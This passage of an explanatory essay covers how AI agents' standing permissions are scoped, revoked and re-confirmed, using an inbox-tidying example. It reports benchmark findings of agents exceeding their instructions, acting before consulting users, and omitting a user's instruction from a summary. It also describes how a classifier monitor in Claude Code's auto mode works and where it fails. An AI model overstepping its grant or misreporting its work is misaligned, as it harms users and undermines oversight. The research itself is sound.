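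Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both systems completed the task in all ten runs, so withdrawing permissions did not reduce task completion in this test. When the agent later tried to use the old access, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other system allowed all ten.

In other tests, agents completed fewer runs under PORTICO. On coding tasks that needed temporary access, they completed 161 of 185 runs (87%), compared with 180 (97%) under a fixed list of allowed tools. Some of that gap came from permissions that were too narrow from the start. In a set of tests on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Santos-Grueiro attributes this difference to permissions that closed too early, a lack of ways to reopen them, and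 agents that didn't ask for them again.

### Cancelling a grant on any change

The strictest rule is to cancel the grant if anything in the agent changes, using a digital fingerprint of the whole agent to detect changes. This would catch a replaced model or a weakened safeguard, but Zhang and Zhang point out that it would also reject many harmless changes. An agent that writes itself a note about the user's favourite font would lose its grant. An agent that saves notes in most sessions would lose its grants so often that it would have almost no use for standing ones.

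Checking only the list of tools would cause fewer interruptions but miss most of the other classes of change. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) suggests that when instructions change, only the permissions affected by the change should be cancelled. If a user tells her assistant to stop archiving newsletters, it can still label receipts.

Zhang and Zhang don't measure how often any of these rules would suspend a grant. They propose experiments that would count harmless changes that stop an agent as well as harmful ones that don't. Without the count of harmless changes, a rule that cancelled every grant would look perfectly safe. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, also recommends reporting valid grants that a system needlessly revoked and the effort needed to authorise them again.

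### Rewriting "Keep my inbox tidy"

The email user could replace her four words with something like this:

> Label my messages so I can find things. You may also archive messages from senders on my newsletter list and move them to the bin after 30 days, up to 50 a day. Only I can change the list. Do nothing else under this permission. Start with labels only. You may archive and bin once I have checked 100 of your suggestions and found no mistakes. This permission survives bug fixes, notes about how I like my mail sorted, new tools that work inside my mailbox, and new versions of the same company's model. After a new version, go back to labels until I have checked another 100 suggestions. Any other change suspends the permission. The permission ends six months from today.

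The first paragraph is the ceiling, the second sets the starting authority and the condition for expanding it, and the third is the envelope. The limits make mistakes recoverable. If the bin keeps messages for 30 days and she checks it every fortnight, she'll have at most 700 new messages to look through each time, and she can restore any of them.

| Upgrade | Does the grant survive? | What the assistant may do next |
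|---|---|---|
| The developer fixes a bug in how labels appear | Yes | The same as before |
| The same company releases a new version of the model | Yes | Label messages, until she has checked 100 suggestions |
| The assistant gains mailbox tools for replying, unsubscribing and permanent deletion | Yes | The same as before, without using the new tools |
| The assistant gains a tool for closing shop accounts | No | Nothing until she renews the grant |
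| The developer switches to another company's model | No | Nothing until she renews the grant |
| The bin starts emptying after a week | No | Nothing until she renews the grant |

One drawback of a strict envelope is that adding the account-closing tool suspends the grant, even though the ceiling already forbids the assistant to close accounts. There is still a good reason to make her look again, because a tool that works on outside websites could also send her mail there. The developer could avoid the interruption by leaving the tool off until she asks for it.

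Her new wording protects her only if software enforces it. The assistant's Gmail token still allows it to write and send mail, so the developer has to put a monitor between the model and Gmail that holds her list, counts the messages and blocks anything she hasn't allowed. The developer also has to notify the monitor of changes, but may not know about all of them, because, as Zhang and Zhang note, a model's provider can change it without telling anyone.

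The envelope also misses changes in her own life, such as a legal dispute that makes her want to keep old mail. The assistant must stop when it learns of something that would change her mind, even if the grant's wording lets it continue.

### Why ceilings are harder to write in ordinary language

A software permission specifies an operation and what it applies to, such as "change labels in this mailbox", so a computer can check whether a request is allowed. An instruction to "tidy" describes a result and can cover any action that helps produce it, so nobody can list in advance which actions it excludes.

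Zhang and Zhang's monitor can mechanically determine whether an action is within the ceiling, but someone or something else has to judge whether it serves the user's goal. They assume a cautious judge that sometimes rejects good actions, and they admit that they don't know how to build a reliable one. Their theorem doesn't depend on this judgement, so it can guarantee a limit on the agent's effects but not that those effects are what the user wanted.

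The PAuth results suggest how often ordinary wording is incomplete. In 29 of the 100 tasks, the original request left out something the server needed. One asked the agent to add a new colleague to the "necessary" Slack channels, and the researchers had to replace this with the channels' names. Those were single tasks the agent could finish straight away, but a standing instruction also has to cover messages nobody has written yet, so the user can't specify every detail beforehand.

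A ceiling that sounds precise can still depend on judgement. If the rewritten grant had said "newsletters" without mentioning a list, the model would have decided which messages counted. A later model might include a school's weekly bulletin or a bank's notices, which would raise the ceiling without any change to the grant's wording. A list of senders that only the user can edit prevents this. The list will miss some newsletters, but the assistant can suggest additions.

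Some limits are hard to turn into lists. A user can reasonably ask an assistant not to embarrass her in front of her colleagues, but no monitor can reliably check a message for embarrassment. Shajari warns that writing a requirement into a system doesn't make it a protection if the system can't observe or enforce it, and adds that many social and ethical requirements are like this. The user can get a firmer guarantee by forbidding the assistant to send anything without her approval, though she'd lose some useful replies.

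A grant with a precise ceiling still needs its ordinary wording. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a company that caps an agent's spending at $500 per transaction. If a user then asks the agent to pay $100, the cap doesn't entitle it to pay $499. The email user's limit of 50 messages a day is also a maximum, so on a day when only three newsletters are old enough to bin, the assistant should bin three.

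## When an agent should ask again, and whether agents do

However well the email user words her new grant, the assistant will eventually meet a case that the wording doesn't settle. It can then interpret the wording itself or ask her. Re-confirmation means asking the principal again before acting on an existing grant. It lets the assistant act on her answer instead of a guess, but it takes up her time.

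### A rule for when to ask

A simple rule compares the two costs. The agent should ask when:

chance that the principal would object × loss if she would have objected > cost of interrupting her

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) credits the idea to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who argued in 1999 that automated assistants should compare the expected downsides of acting with those of deferring to the user.

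Suppose there is a 3% chance that the user would object to an action, and interrupting her costs $1 of her time. If an unwanted action would cost her $20, acting without asking costs her 60 cents on average, so the agent should go ahead. If it would cost her $2,000, the average is $60, so the agent should ask. At 3%, the two costs are equal when the possible loss is about $33.

A more capable agent can do more damage with the same instruction. When the email assistant could only label messages, a mistake meant the user spent a minute searching. If it can close a shop account, a mistake could lose her a gift card balance and the receipts she needs for a warranty claim. The assistant should then ask first, even if she is no more likely to object than before.

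A user is more likely to object if her instruction is old or her circumstances have changed. If she gave the instruction yesterday, 3% might be a fair estimate of the chance that she objects. Two years later, she may have changed jobs or forgotten the instruction, and the chance might be 10%. The table shows the average cost of acting without asking.

| Chance that she would object | Possible loss of $20 | Possible loss of $2,000 |
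|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.60, so act | $60, so ask |
| 10% | $2, so ask | $200, so ask |

The agent has to apply the rule to the whole job, because small risks add up. Suppose each deletion of an old message has a 3% chance of being unwelcome, and an unwelcome deletion costs the user 50 cents. The average cost is 1.5 cents per message, which is too low to justify a $1 interruption. But deleting 40,000 messages would cost the user $600 on average, and one question could have covered them all.

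### What the rule leaves out

The average loss can be small even when one possible loss is disastrous. The user can afford to lose $20 now and then, but no sum of money would make up for the assistant permanently deleting the only copy of her late father's letters. She might reasonably want it to ask before any permanent deletion, however small the estimated risk. With a reversible action, she loses at most the time it takes to undo it, as long as she notices soon enough.

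The rule also depends on the agent's own estimates. If the true chance of an objection is 3% and the agent puts it at 0.3%, a possible loss of $200 seems to justify only 60 cents of caution instead of $6. The agent is most likely to make this mistake when asking matters most. For example, an assistant that has misread "tidy" as permission to close shop accounts will also think the user is unlikely to object when it closes one.

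People may want to make a decision themselves even if the agent would have chosen correctly. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science students use the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rate each one on scales from 1 to 5. When the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, their wish to be asked first averaged 4.65, the highest of the five tasks, and their trust fell to 3.10. Checking whether coursework was ready to submit had higher stakes but didn't provoke the same reaction, perhaps because the students could verify the result. Students disliked the agent acting without a preview even when they rated its work a success, which the researchers call "delegation regret".

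The study was small, and its participants were new to agents. Still, it suggests that the rule leaves out a kind of harm if "loss" means only money or damage. A designer could also count it as a loss when the agent makes a decision the user wanted to make, but then the agent would have to estimate how much she cares about being asked. It is safer to let her name the decisions she wants to make herself.

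### What happened when agents asked

AuthorizationBench, on which agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, also recorded when they consulted the user. Zhang and colleagues gave every task a simulated user who replied only when contacted. This user approved proposals within the instruction and refused the forbidden action, but never warned about it unprompted. An agent could therefore get a reliable answer by describing what it planned to do.

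Agents consulted this user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The odds of overstepping were 40% lower when the agent consulted the user, after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task.

This is an association, so it doesn't prove that asking prevented the violations. Agents may have asked more often on tasks where the limits were easier to see, and would have respected those limits anyway. Frequent asking also isn't enough on its own. GLM 5.3 asked in about 30% of its runs and overstepped in 23.7%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in 8.3% and overstepped in just under 20%.

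Some of the failures happened because the agent contacted the user too late. In 313 runs, the agent both overstepped and contacted the user at some point. In 214 of these (68.4%), it made contact only after its first unauthorised action, when the user could object to that action but no longer prevent it.

The agents were also inconsistent. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations of model, harness and effort, and 24.3% of these sets of three runs contained at least one violation. A single test in which an agent behaves well is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

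One of the benchmark's 14 kinds of pressure closely matches the problem of old instructions. The agent's memory contains an expired instruction that still seems to apply, but the agent could find out that the situation has changed. In an invented example, the memory might say to send the monthly figures to a particular accountant, while the staff directory shows that this accountant has left. A careful agent would check the directory or ask before sending them.

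Zhang and colleagues report no separate rate for expired instructions, which are one kind of ordinary pressure. They compare ordinary pressures as a group with malicious ones, such as a forged approval planted by an attacker. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious pressure. The rate for expired instructions could be higher or lower than the ordinary group's average.

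Each run also had a limit of five minutes and 35 turns. A planted memory can imitate a two-year-old instruction, but such a short test can't show what happens over two years as an agent gains tools, rewrites its notes and gets used to being approved. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test failures that develop over days or repeated sessions.

### Models that would ask, until they have to act

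A model may identify that it should ask and still not ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared how often ten models did each, using 156 short scenarios. Each scenario gives an instruction, some background and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

Many of the scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, a user says, "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." The proposed action is either to move a thumbnail image to the bin, where it stays for 30 days, or to delete it permanently. A model that considers whether an action can be undone should be more likely to act in the first case.

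Models responded most strongly to whether the user had requested the action. When the instruction no longer included it, the share of trials in which they chose to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Making the action irreversible reduced that share by 17 to 63 points, depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, although the students in the OpenClaw study most wanted the agent to seek approval when it was about to email someone. Each feature appeared in only three families of scenarios, so the figures may not hold in others.

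Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools. The models could always ask the user, but all ten asked less often than they had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but asked the user a question in only 4.2% of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

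The experiment doesn't show why. In the tasks, the model wasn't shown the proposed action and had to construct its own, and permission was never mentioned. A list of options that includes "ask" may also remind a model to consider asking. Whatever the reason, a developer who tests a model's caution by asking what it would do will probably overestimate how often it checks with users.

The models did much better when a written rule settled the matter. Pochampally tested three of them on cases where a policy stated when to act and when to ask. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, was between 97.3% and 100%, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. They also made the right choice at all 17 decision points adapted from a retail customer-service benchmark.

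This helps anyone who writes grants, because a model can apply "Ask me before deleting anything permanently" much more easily than an unstated expectation. But the rule has to cover the action and still be in the model's context when it acts. The PocketOS rule covered only git commands, and the agent's summary left out Summer Yue's instruction to wait.

People also disagree about the right answer when there is no written rule. The three computer science students who labelled the 156 DelegationBench scenarios all agreed on only 79. In scenarios where the user hadn't requested the action, at least two of them often thought the agent should go ahead anyway. Users might therefore disagree about whether a model that asks in such a case is being sensible or irritating.

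### What users complain about

Users complain more often about agents that ask too little than about agents that ask too much. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled delegated work. They used a language model to classify the complaints and found 6,623 reported failures. In 276 of these (4.2%), the agent took a consequential step without asking, and in 81 (1.2%) it asked when it should have carried on.

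These figures don't show how often either problem occurs. People are more likely to write about a deleted database than about an unnecessary question. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often Reddit users reported a type of failure and how many survey participants had experienced it.

The survey is more informative about how much each failure matters. Participants gave needless asking an average severity of 1.93 out of 5, one of the lowest scores among the 23 types of failure. They considered acting without asking both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, but their answers fit the decision rule's assumption that one interruption usually does little harm compared with a consequential mistake.

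That holds for a single question, but a user who has to answer a hundred a day stops reading them.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people have to approve one request after another. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which people assigned to check a machine's recommendations came to accept them without checking them properly.

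Users of Claude Code approve nearly everything it asks about. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with access reviews, a high approval rate could mean that most requests are fine. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they seem willing to disagree when they see something worth reading.

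Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through a coding session, one request for approval showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user, which may have made them careless, but that wouldn't easily explain why they refused fewer commands later in the session.

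The decision rule assumes that the user's answer is reliable. If she might approve something by reflex, asking is worth less:

benefit of asking = chance that she would object × loss × chance that she notices

Suppose there is a 3% chance that a user would object to an action, with a possible loss of $400, for an average loss of $12. If she notices 17% of bad requests, asking her saves about $2 on average, which justifies a $1 interruption. If she notices only 5%, asking saves 60 cents and isn't worth it. The action is still just as risky, so the agent shouldn't go ahead merely because asking isn't worthwhile. It needs some other protection, such as choosing a step she can undo.

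Each unnecessary question therefore makes the next important one less likely to work. It also encourages people to stop the questions altogether. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule letting it run some commands without asking. According to Anthropic, many of those rules allow any Python program, which in practice means any command.

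Users also grant more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users automatically approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

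A summary of the same study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, adds that the longest stretches of unbroken work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Users were handing over more work to agents that could already do it.

### Ways to ask less

One response to approval fatigue is to ask about larger units of work. A plan for the whole job takes longer to read than a single command, but the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people consider them. The email assistant could propose a month's deletions in one list. This works only if the agent follows the plan, and 11.5% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected involved agents that departed from an expected or agreed course.

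Another response is to have software, rather than the user, review most actions. Anthropic calls this "auto mode" and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. A separate model, called a classifier, checks actions that could do real damage and blocks those that seem dangerous or outside what the user asked for. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

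The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Auto mode also sets aside very broad saved approvals, such as a rule that allows every Python program, because they would let commands skip the check.

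In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people who choose auto mode may do different work. Anthropic is also promoting its own product, though it recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

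In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far while trying to help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might have said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), which doesn't mention overwriting the project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier. Anthropic says the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" but doesn't check whether that evidence covers the damage the action could do.

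The classifier that replaces the user's approval can make the same mistake as the agent, treating a small permission as a large one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and a stricter version would have blocked more of them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

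Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both ask for judgement rather than setting a threshold.

OpenAI added principles for agents to its Model Spec in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the assistant should act like a consultant with an agreed scope of work. It must limit its actions, subgoals and costs to those the user has explicitly or implicitly accepted. It should also minimise irreversible actions, tell the user about them and prefer reversible steps. The company's notes on its August 2026 revision list no change to these principles.

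OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells an assistant given unclear instructions to work out which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's intentions, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It warns, for example, against deleting all of a user's files after a request to clean up the desktop, a mistake very close to the inbox example. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents are expected to fill in details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

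The January 2026 text of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to stay within what its principals have requested and authorised, and to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. It gives more attention to the time lost by waiting. On a long task, Claude should look for ways to avoid stopping, such as asking a question and working on something else in the meantime, or making choices that people can easily see and reverse. It should be especially cautious just before a destructive action, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

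The two documents would usually lead to the same behaviour, though OpenAI puts more weight on what the user has agreed to and Anthropic on when to stop. "Implicit" agreement is the difficult part of OpenAI's version, because an agent with a two-year-old instruction could claim that the instruction implied almost anything. Anthropic addresses a related temptation by telling Claude to be careful about concluding that a safeguard or boundary doesn't apply in a particular case. Neither document gives an age at which an agreement becomes too old to rely on, so a principal who wants such a limit has to set it.

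### When the answer will probably be yes

One objection to asking again is that it is pointless when the principal will almost certainly agree. Medical researchers face this objection when they want to use participants' data in a way the original consent didn't clearly cover. They can contact every participant again, which is slow and expensive, or assume that people who volunteered once would do so again.

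*Glad You Asked* (Ludman and colleagues, 2010) describes how researchers sought new consent from 1,340 participants in an existing study before putting their genetic and health data into a federal database for other scientists to use. 1,159 (86%) agreed, and the team then interviewed 365 of them. Asking had made no difference to what happened to these people's data, but 69% said it was very important that the researchers had asked, and another 21% said it was somewhat important.

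Many also rejected less demanding alternatives. Two-thirds (67%) considered it unacceptable for researchers merely to notify people, and 40% objected to including people's data unless they opted out. An agent that reports its actions afterwards, as many did in AuthorizationBench, also only notifies people.

The interviews left out the people who hadn't agreed, who might have felt even more strongly. But the study involved a single question about sensitive data, and participants might have felt differently about being asked every ten minutes. The study supports asking before a new kind of use, but not each time the same use recurs.

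Its figures also show that asking can be worthwhile even when people would probably agree. If 86% of people agree, up to 14% might object, and at that rate the decision rule favours asking a question that costs $1 whenever the possible loss is more than about $7.

### Signs that should prompt a question

An agent can't calculate the chance of an objection precisely, but it can look for signs that an old grant may not cover what it is about to do:

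- The action is of a new kind, such as the first deletion by an assistant that has only labelled messages.
- The principal couldn't undo it, or it would commit her to someone else.
- The action is familiar, but the amount of money or number of items is far larger than before.
- The model, the tools or the safeguards have changed since she gave the grant.
- The permission comes from a note with no date or source, which could be false authority.
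- Something suggests that her circumstances have changed, as when an email mentions a legal dispute.
- The agent's case for acting rests on a single past approval, or on what she "must have meant".
- The agent has met an obstacle, and the way around it needs a credential or tool that nobody gave it for this task.

Some of these signs may already have suspended the grant automatically, if its envelope covers them. In other cases, one sign may not be reason enough to ask. For example, an assistant running on a new version of its model has no need to ask before labelling a receipt, because a wrong label does almost no harm, but it has good reason to ask before emptying the archive on an old instruction.

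An agent has to ask a question that the principal's answer can settle. When models in DelegationBench asked a simple question about permission, Pochampally replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action," and the model took the action in 117 of 120 cases (97.5%). When the question was about timing, the same reply led to action only a third of the time, since "yes" doesn't settle whether to act now or later.

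"May I continue tidying your inbox?" is also a poor question, because a yes would leave the assistant with the same vague permission. It could instead write: "I can now delete mail permanently. May I delete the 1,200 newsletters from before 2025 that you never opened? The list is attached, and I'll keep them until you reply." If she says yes, the assistant should record her approval of those 1,200 deletions and ask again before it permanently deletes anything else.
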